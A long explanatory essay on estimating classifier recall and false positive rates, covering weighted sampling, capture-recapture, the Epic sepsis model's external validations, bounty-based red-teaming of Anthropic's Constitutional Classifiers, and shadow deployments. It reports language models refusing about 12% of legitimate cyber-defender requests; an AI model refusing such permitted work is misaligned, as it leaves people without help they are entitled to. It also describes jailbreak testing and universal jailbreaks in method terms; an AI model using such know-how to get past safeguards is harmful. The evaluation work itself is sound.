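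Even a perfectly random sample can give a wrong count of misses if the labellers make mistakes. Testers should mix in some flagged inputs so that the labellers can't tell what the classifier decided. They can also add known harmful inputs and count how many the labellers recognise. A labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of benign inputs as harmful would report about three false misses in the sample of 3,000, which would scale up to 990 in the whole batch. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

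Sometimes people can't label the sample. Privacy and legal rules prevented anyone from reading the inputs replayed in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, so an automatic grader labeled them. Recall calculated from such labels measures agreement with the grader.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that user reports can put an upper limit on recall, because confirmed reports of harmful content that a platform left up give a minimum number of misses. If users report three of the five misses in the running example, recall is at most 95 out of 98, or 97%. This limit holds however few people report, provided that reviewers confirm the reports under the original policy and evidence. The article is theoretical and includes no test on real data. Combined with the clean sample of 3,000, the reports would show only that recall was probably between 9%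 and 97%.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold than among inputs with very low scores, so testers can label more inputs just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, they record each input's chance of selection and weight each miss by one divided by that chance. In stratified sampling, they divide the inputs into bands and sample each band at its own rate. In importance sampling, they let the chance vary from input to input, for example with the score.

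Suppose testers in the running example label 2,000 of the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged inputs and 1,000 of the other 985,906. They find two misses in the upper band and none in the lower. Each upper-band miss counts double because they labeled half the band, so they estimate four misses and a recall of 95 out of 99, or 96%. This estimate is close to the true 95%, but its guarantee is weaker than that of the simple random sample. The lower band could still contain about 2,960 misses even though none appeared in 1,000 labels, so recall could be as low as 3%.

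The estimate is trustworthy only if harmful inputs rarely get very low scores. A classifier that doesn't recognise some kind of harm may give it very low scores, and those are the misses testers most need to know about. If the sample included a single miss from the lower band, it would count as 986 misses and cut the estimated recall to 9%. More often the sample would include no misses from that band. Even if the band contained 100, there would be a 90% chance of sampling none of them.

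*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) mixes some uniform random picks into its importance sampling, so that every record has a minimum chance of selection. Without them, the sample could entirely miss a group of positives with low scores, and the recall estimate would be biased.

Pinterest uses weighted audits for a model that lets some content skip human review. The model looks for low-quality content, which is much more common than the harms in the running example. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company audits some of the items that skip review, records each item's chance of being audited, and weights the results. Pinterest also caps extreme weights so that one rare find can't dominate the estimate, but the cap tends to make the miss rate look lower than it is.

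Marchant and Rubinstein also update each item's chance of selection as labels come in. They tested this on 53,753 pairs of records, with about one pair in 1,000 referring to the same thing. With 5,000 labels, their method gave precision-recall curves close to the true one, while they called the curves from simple random sampling "essentially useless". Fixed weights based on the classifier's scores did about as well when those scores were accurate. These results are encouraging for harms the classifier partly detects, but less so for harms it misses entirely.

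### Using a second detector

Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For a classifier, the harmful inputs it flags are the first catch, and those found by a separate detector are the second.

Suppose a second detector finds 60 harmful inputs in the running example's traffic, and the classifier also flagged 57 of them. The classifier's estimated recall is 57 out of 60, or 95%, with a Wilson interval from 86% to 98%. The estimated total number of harmful inputs is 95 × 60 / 57, or 100. If the second detector also has a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers have to read about 10,000 more flagged inputs, far fewer than a random sample would require.

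The method assumes that the classifier is equally likely to catch a harmful input whether or not the second detector finds it. This often isn't true, because both tend to catch obvious cases and miss subtle ones. Suppose there are really 200 harmful inputs, half obvious and half subtle, and neither detector catches any subtle ones. The classifier could still catch 95 and the second detector 60, with 57 caught by both. The estimated recall would still be 57/60, or 95%, but the true recall would be 95/200, or 47.5%.

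Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for counting wrongful removals of content because audits and appeals tend to find the same mistakes. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to be appealed.

Testers can't detect the dependence with only two detectors, because the three counts are just enough to produce the estimate. With a third detector, they can compare the estimates from different pairs, and disagreement suggests dependence. Agreement is weaker evidence of independence, because all three detectors may miss the same kinds of input. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a way to guarantee independence by drawing the second catch at random from the whole population. But a random catch will contain almost no harmful inputs, which was the original problem.

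*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists the standard requirements, which also include a population that does not change between the catches, no duplicates, and correct matching of the items found in both. For example, if one detector classifies messages and the other classifies accounts, testers need to convert the results to the same unit before counting the overlap.

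### Planting known harmful inputs

Testers can also add harmful inputs to the traffic and count how many the classifier flags. Because they know which inputs they planted, they don't have to search the unflagged traffic for misses. If the classifier catches all of 60 independent planted inputs, the rule of three gives a recall of at least 95% on inputs of that kind, with 95% confidence. The planted inputs should go through every step that a real input would, because a test that skips the earlier filters or the usual formatting may give a different result.

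The method assumes that the classifier is as likely to catch planted inputs as real harmful ones. Testers usually plant examples they know about, and the classifier's training data may include similar ones. The classifier may therefore catch every planted input and still miss every example of a new attack.

A method from document review avoids much of this problem by using real examples. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes the "target method", in which reviewers label random documents until they find ten relevant ones. They then start a new search without giving the software those ten labels, and stop when it has found them all. This result gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%. But at a base rate of 0.01%, reviewers would have to label about 100,000 random inputs to find ten harmful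 ones.

When planted examples are artificial, testers can compare them with real harmful inputs found through user reports or random samples. If nearly all the planted inputs score close to the maximum but the real ones often score near the threshold, the planted ones are too easy. A clearer sign of the same problem is that the classifier misses a real harmful input of a kind nobody planted. Testers should report the result as recall on planted examples and say where those examples came from.

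## Testing on data from other places and later dates

Testing a classifier on one service's traffic shows how it performs there during the period the data covers. The results may differ at another hospital, with users in another country or on next year's traffic, even if nobody changes the classifier, and external validation measures that difference.

### What can differ in a new setting

The inputs may differ, since a cancer centre treats sicker patients than a community hospital. Staff may record the same facts differently, for example if one laboratory returns blood counts within the hour and another takes half a day. The new setting may also define the outcome differently, or the outcome may be more or less common there. If the threshold stays fixed, these changes have different effects:

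| What changes | Recall | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs become rarer, but of the same kinds | Same | Falls | Scores too high |
| Harmful inputs become harder to recognise | Falls | Falls | Upset |
| Benign inputs look more like harmful ones | Same | Falls | Upset |
| Different recording shifts the scores | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Upset |
| The definition of harm changes | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Upset |

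If the only change is that harmful inputs become rarer, developers can correct the classifier's probabilities by rescaling the odds. They need labelled data from the new setting to correct for other changes.

A change in the definition of "harmful" is easy to mistake for a failing classifier. Suppose the service in the running example adopts a broader policy under which another 100 borderline inputs count as harmful, and the classifier already flags 20 of them. Recall falls from 95% to 57.5% and precision rises from 0.94% to 1.14%, even though every input has the same score as before.

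### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

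*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied data for developing it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (about 7%). The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

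The classifier caught 843 sepsis cases, with a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its false positive rate was about 17%, so a flag slightly less than doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. All but 183 of the 843 patients received antibiotics in good time anyway. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each patient whose treatment an alert might have brought forward.

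Karandeep Singh, one of the evaluators, offered two explanations in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had miscalculated.

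Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said that the evaluation had skipped the analysis and tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

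A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, so that criticism is fair, but the model would then have missed even more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan's hospital used it for its own alerts. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but hospitals have to weigh them against the 6,971 flags.

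### When the model made its predictions

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence about timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They assigned each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff time, then repeated this with different cutoff times.

| Scores included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
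|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. An ordinary test at a new hospital would not reveal this leakage, because doctors there also order antibiotics for patients they think have sepsis.

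In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so the model's flags were no more informative than picking patients at random. Some of the fall in performance may come from the test method, because patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, whereas the others typically stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score. Even so, the model's AUC at this one hospital was above Epic's figures, far below them, or no better than chance, depending on which scores the testers counted.

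The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Chance explained almost none of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

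### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can adapt it to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adapted it first. The study therefore tested Epic's method in new places, but it tested each adapted model only on later patients from the same place.

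| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the AUCs were about as good as the developer's or better. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site on the same patients. At 60% recall, version 1 had a precision of 7% to 14%.

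The last rows of the table show that hospitals with similar AUCs can differ in precision. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's error rates would have given a precision of about 50%. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

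Recording practices also affected the results. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the evaluators excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. The model could not have given a reliable warning for them, and if they count as misses, recall falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

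The alerts may also have influenced the labels. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Patients who had sepsis but never received treatment were not counted as cases, so missing them did not lower the model's measured performance. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years, which is reassuring. But version 1 was already sending alerts in those years, so a bias common to both versions would not show up in this comparison.

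### Three definitions of one disease

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition. They recorded version 2's scores, which staff could not see, for 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. They then labelled the same encounters using three definitions: one common in research, one used for US hospital quality reports, and one used for public health surveillance.

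| | Research | Quality reporting | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual risk | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The model was trained on the research definition, but its AUC was highest for quality reporting. Its precision-recall area was lower there, mainly because fewer patients met the definition. That area was 13 times better than chance for quality reporting and 8 times better for research. The gaps in the last row are all larger than the base rates, so Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

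Their results also show how much the AUC depends on the mix of patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis by the research definition. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had it, and the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A hospital that sends more people home can therefore have a higher AUC even if its model is no better at finding sepsis among admitted patients. This may partly explain the high AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical encounter lasted about five hours, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon.

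### Typical losses, and how rare outside tests are

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model on patients from a hospital that had not supplied training data. That share rose from 7.1% of studies published in 2018 to 23.9% in the most recent full year it covered.

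AUC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospitals (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052), but the change varied widely. AUC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the comparisons, and by 0.391 in the worst, but rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. A rise usually means that the new patients were easier to classify.

These figures may understate the losses in ordinary hospitals. Two public collections of US intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83.3% of the externally tested studies, and 42.9% used no other data. Many researchers have worked with both collections for years, so these tests used rather familiar data. The review also pooled only AUC, and just 45 of the 84 studies reported precision, so a reader cannot tell how many false alarms a typical model would produce at a new hospital.

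Studies in other fields of medicine often lack external tests too. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) found that 23% of the studies it reviewed reported a test on an independent group of people. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) found that models for childhood appendicitis often had no external test. One exception is a risk calculator that had an AUC of 0.89 when researchers tested it on 2,089 children at eleven community emergency departments.

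Bašković and Pogorelić also describe a model with an AUC of about 0.996 on outside patients, and they regard such high scores as more often a warning sign than a success. If most of the outside patients have advanced appendicitis, almost any test will look accurate. Patients with unclear symptoms are harder to diagnose, and an outside hospital's records may contain few of them. A tester should therefore compare the outside patients with the original ones before comparing the scores.

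Commercial use does not depend on outside testing. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the sepsis model, although nobody had yet published a multicentre test of it. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Errors that fall on one group

An outside test can also show whom the errors affect, if the testers know which groups to compare. Tuzhykov tested the commercial text-safety service on 2,332 synthetic messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages, including Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian. The vendor listed its Ukrainian support as beta, so one might have expected more misses in Ukrainian.

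| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, written in Ukrainian | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% | 0% |
| Messages from perpetrators, all languages | 95.1% | n/a |
| Reports by third parties, all languages | 63.6% | n/a |

The service missed no more harm in Ukrainian than in English, though the Surzhyk figures rest on only 95 messages. Its performance differed greatly by speaker. It caught nearly all messages from people committing fraud or abuse, but missed more than a third of messages from bystanders reporting it. A platform that relies on bystander reports would therefore have much lower recall than the overall figure. Tuzhykov did not use the service's special settings for such reports, so a customer who does might get better results.

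Recall also varied with the source of the test messages. Two families of language models wrote nearly all of them, and the service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages from one family and 89.5% from the other. It caught 19 of 28 (67.9%) from a third family. With so few messages the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that recall on messages written by people could also be lower. The vendor had engaged the company that commissioned the study, gave Tuzhykov free access, and could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control.

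Results for a service of this kind can go out of date quickly. During the study, the vendor released new versions almost daily. Tuzhykov resent 443 of the messages unchanged to the next release, and recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false positive rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. An outside result therefore applies only to the release tested. The vendor's published description was of a different model.

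False positives can be just as concentrated. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 real requests to language models, all from defenders in a US student competition where teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright. These refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate classifier, but they affect the user in the same way as a false positive that blocks the request.

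Refusals were most common for some of the most important work. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorised did not help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

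This problem could well go unnoticed in a test on general traffic. Suppose defenders send 1% of a service's benign requests, and the service wrongly blocks 12.2% of theirs but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate of 0.22% sounds low, but more than half of the wrongly blocked requests come from defenders. The competition is a narrow sample, and it contained no harmful requests, so the study can't show how many attackers would have been blocked by the same caution. But it identifies a group that operators of safety classifiers should test separately.

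### Why old data is not enough

A good external result on existing records is much better evidence than a good result on a random split, but it is not a prospective test. The records already exist when the testers decide which patients to exclude, how to define the outcome and when to stop counting scores. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, changing only when to stop counting scores lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.47. Testers who try several reasonable options and report the best will overstate performance, even if they never change the classifier.

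Old records can also differ from what the classifier would have received at the time. Staff correct entries and add late results, and a database may store a blood test under the time the sample was taken, even if the result arrived an hour later. A classifier that reads the finished record may then use information that nobody had when the alert would have gone off. Records from before the classifier was introduced also cannot show how people respond to it. For example, doctors may order more tests after an alert, and attackers may reword a blocked request.

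A study can collect its scores live and still leave some choices until later. The 2026 study of version 2, whose title calls it prospective, used scores that the software had computed in real time, but Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold afterwards, at the score that gave 60% recall on the test patients. A hospital that had chosen its threshold from the previous year's patients might have had a recall well above or below 60%.

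Testers who have only old data can still avoid some of these problems. Before they open the outside records, they can write down the classifier version, threshold, outcome definition and exclusions. They can also give the classifier only the entries that existed at the time of each prediction. They should report recall and the false positive rate first at the developer's threshold, then at one adjusted to the new site. If the results are poor at the developer's threshold but good at the adjusted one, the classifier still ranks the inputs well, and the new site needs its own threshold. If the results are poor at both, the testers can relabel a sample using the developer's definition to find out whether the classifier has failed or the two sites define the outcome differently.

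## Testing against people who try to get past the classifier

People who want help with a weapon may reword a request after a classifier blocks it. The harmful inputs then depend on the classifier, and data from another site or a later year may contain nothing like them. Testers therefore use red-teaming, which means asking or paying people to try to defeat a safeguard to measure how hard it is.

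### Why recall on a fixed set is not enough

Recall is an average over the harmful inputs in a test. If a test set contains 20 styles of harmful request in equal numbers, and a classifier catches every request in 19 styles and none in the other, its recall is 95%. If attackers find the style it misses and all switch to it, recall in use falls to 0%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A larger test set with the same mix of styles would only measure the 95% more precisely.

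Attackers can also try again after a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison of attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. One method scored 89% and another 31%, but they object that the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers state the attackers' goals, their resources and what counts as success before comparing rates.

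Grading errors can distort these rates, just as labelling errors distort recall. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each defeat 50% of the time. The grader grades 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

### What testers can measure instead

Red-teamers can report several things that a fixed test set can't provide:

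- **Successes per thousand attempts.** These are easy to count, but one attempt may take an hour of thought and another may be one of thousands that a program sends automatically.
- **Time or money spent before the first success.** *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis for this, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. These methods also count the effort of people who never succeeded.
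- **How general the success is.** An attack that works on one question is less useful than one that works on a whole subject.
- **Who did the testing.** The result depends on the testers' skill, their pay and what they knew about the system.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that vulnerability has practical meaning only relative to attackers' budgets and incentives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend trying attacks from a pool of candidates until one worked across a whole subject. It gives less weight to successful attacks that are nearly the same. Where no candidate worked, it reports with 95% confidence that a successful search would cost at least $14,200. That figure assumes the attacker searches this way, and someone with a new idea might spend much less.

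### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores Claude's reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

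The team was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need help with most of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar model. The real protection is probably weaker, because attackers can retry failed steps.

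Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before, to a bounty programme run through HackerOne, a company that organises paid security testing. The researchers counted 183 of them as active, which meant a person had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The testers had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

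For each question, language models listed the key points in answers from a model without safeguards, then scored the testers' answers against that list. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

The researchers estimated the total hours testers spent by dividing the usage logs into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each tester was active. They chose the block length that best fitted the hours 69 testers had reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it will be too high if testers overstated their hours.

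None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five. The prototype resisted attacks well, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so no service could have used it. The grading was generous to attackers, as Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long and general and left out details an attacker would need.

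One report at first seemed to answer everything, but the team traced it to a software fault that released some text after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifier. That is reasonable when judging the classifier alone, but in a live service the same fault would have helped an attacker as much as a classifier error would.

### A fixed test and a public challenge

Anthropic then built a version focused on chemical weapons that refused far fewer harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 4.4% of synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The test used thousands of attempts, so the margin of error was about half a percentage point. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single technique in the set got answers to all ten of its questions, which they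 took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a kind of attack that the fixed test had not revealed.

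The success rate depends on which users are counted. Four people passed every question. The 339 people who passed at least one question had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, which gives about 0.013 successes per thousand chats. All 13,960 users together had more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours, which gives about 0.005 successes per thousand chats.

Pay may also have mattered. Anthropic announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and all four successes came after that, though participants had also had more time to learn by then. The earlier bounty programme paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, so its result is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do.

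The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

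### Thirteen failures against two

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose main change is an "exchange classifier" that judges each reply together with the request that led to it. A later version has two stages: a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The final production system uses a probe as its first stage and flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a silent run.

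Bounty hunters attacked four systems, with eight target questions for each and maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed on more than five of the eight questions, with the pass mark again set at half the unguarded model's score. The table lists these as serious failures and adds a 95% interval for each rate.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
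|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Two failures are too few to establish that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues draw that conclusion because the exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half as high, but the interval for the older design lies almost wholly inside the one for the exchange classifier. These intervals treat the failures as Poisson counts, which assumes that they occur independently and at a constant rate.

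Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so testing the difference directly is better. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems. If the systems were equally hard to defeat, it would have about 3.7 of the 15 failures on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The counts are compatible with the exchange classifier having a failure rate anywhere from a twentieth of the older design's to twice it. If the new design halved the failure rate, testers would need roughly 2.5 million queries against each system for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

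Even these calculations are too optimistic, because the queries are not independent. A tester may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, then find several variations of it within an hour. As with near-duplicate test prompts, 13 failures that were variations on five discoveries would count as only five events. Testers also differ greatly in skill, so one talented person joining or leaving could change the result. The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier, because the team counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

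The comparison between the two systems was otherwise fair. The team set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, so the exchange classifier did not do better simply by blocking more. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the team had earlier evidence that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

Comparisons with the two later systems are harder to interpret because the programme changed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Testers may therefore have stopped looking for attacks that answered only six or seven questions, though such attacks still count as serious failures.

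### Time to discovery and the skill of the testers

The time testers spent finding attacks gives some further support to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design passed on all eight questions, and testers reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. A plausible reason for the improvement is that some replies look harmless until one reads the request. But the 100 hours is a single self-reported figure.

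Discovery times also leave out the hours of everyone who searched and found nothing. If ten people each give up after 100 hours and another succeeds in 30, the reported discovery time is 30 hours, but the group spent 1,030 hours on one success. The only serious failure of the production system was reportedly found after 30 hours, while all testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. If failures are treated as a Poisson count, one failure in 1,736 hours is compatible with an average of about 310 to 69,000 hours per failure.

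Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. This is weak evidence that the production system is harder to defeat, because it had only one failure and the older design had 13. The shortest of 13 times will usually be less than a single time, even if both systems are equally hard to defeat.

The testers' skill can reverse the conclusion. No bounty hunter found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, according to the paper, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers in the same kind of bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the production system, but this does not show that such experts would fail to find one.

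The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how much effort its experts need to jailbreak a model. It found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a similar improvement for some models, from ten minutes to seven hours. It also reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a figure for one subject may not apply to another. Attackers who adapt have often defeated published defences, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

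### What a red-team result supports

One serious failure in 198,000 queries does not mean the classifier's recall was 99.9995%, because many of those queries were experiments by people still looking for a method. Someone who already knows the successful attack can skip that search. On the eight target questions, that attack got at least six answers past the classifier.

The result does indicate how much effort it took to get past the classifier. Bounty hunters testing the production system could earn up to $35,000 and had sample questions and grading lists. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one attack that passed on at least six of eight questions. This is reassuring for a service that expects curious amateurs, but a service that expects a funded team with specialist knowledge and automated tools needs a test by people with similar resources.

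The statement applies only to the version tested and to finding an attack for the first time. If someone publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes until the operator blocks it.

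## Running the classifier on live inputs

Red-teaming measures how hard it is to get harmful requests past a classifier, but not how often the classifier will flag the innocent requests that make up nearly all of a service's traffic. Old records give only a rough estimate of that rate, because traffic changes. A shadow deployment, or silent run, measures it on live inputs before the classifier's output affects anyone.

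### How to run a shadow deployment

1. **Freeze the classifier.** This includes everything around the model, such as the code that formats inputs and shortens long conversations. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system end to end, because faults in the surrounding software can let attackers through even if the classifier is perfect.
2. **Set the threshold on earlier data.** Recent ordinary traffic is best.
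3. **Write down the expected flag rate.** In the running example, this is about 1.01%. The operator should also write down how large a difference would delay the launch.
4. **Run silently for whole weeks.** Weekday and weekend users may ask about different things. If an older classifier already blocks some inputs, the new one should receive them before the old one removes them. Otherwise its flag rate will look too low.
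5. **Label a sample.** Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged inputs, again mixed with some unflagged ones.
6. **Compare the results with the forecast.** The operator should do this for each day and each group of users as well as overall.

A week of the running example's traffic contains 7,000,000 inputs, of which the classifier flags about 70,700. Suppose reviewers label 500 of the flagged inputs and find five harmful. The estimated precision is then 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.4% to 2.3%, so the upper end is more than five times the lower. But the same interval implies that between 97.7% and 99.6% of flags are wrong, which puts the false positive rate between about 0.99% and 1.01%. When harm is rare, a few hundred labels are enough to measure the false positive rate precisely.

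They provide almost no information about recall, because the week's 35 misses are somewhere among 6.9 million unflagged inputs. Finding them requires the sampling methods described earlier. Attackers also have nothing to adapt to while the classifier runs silently, so any recall figure from the run applies only to people who don't know the classifier exists.

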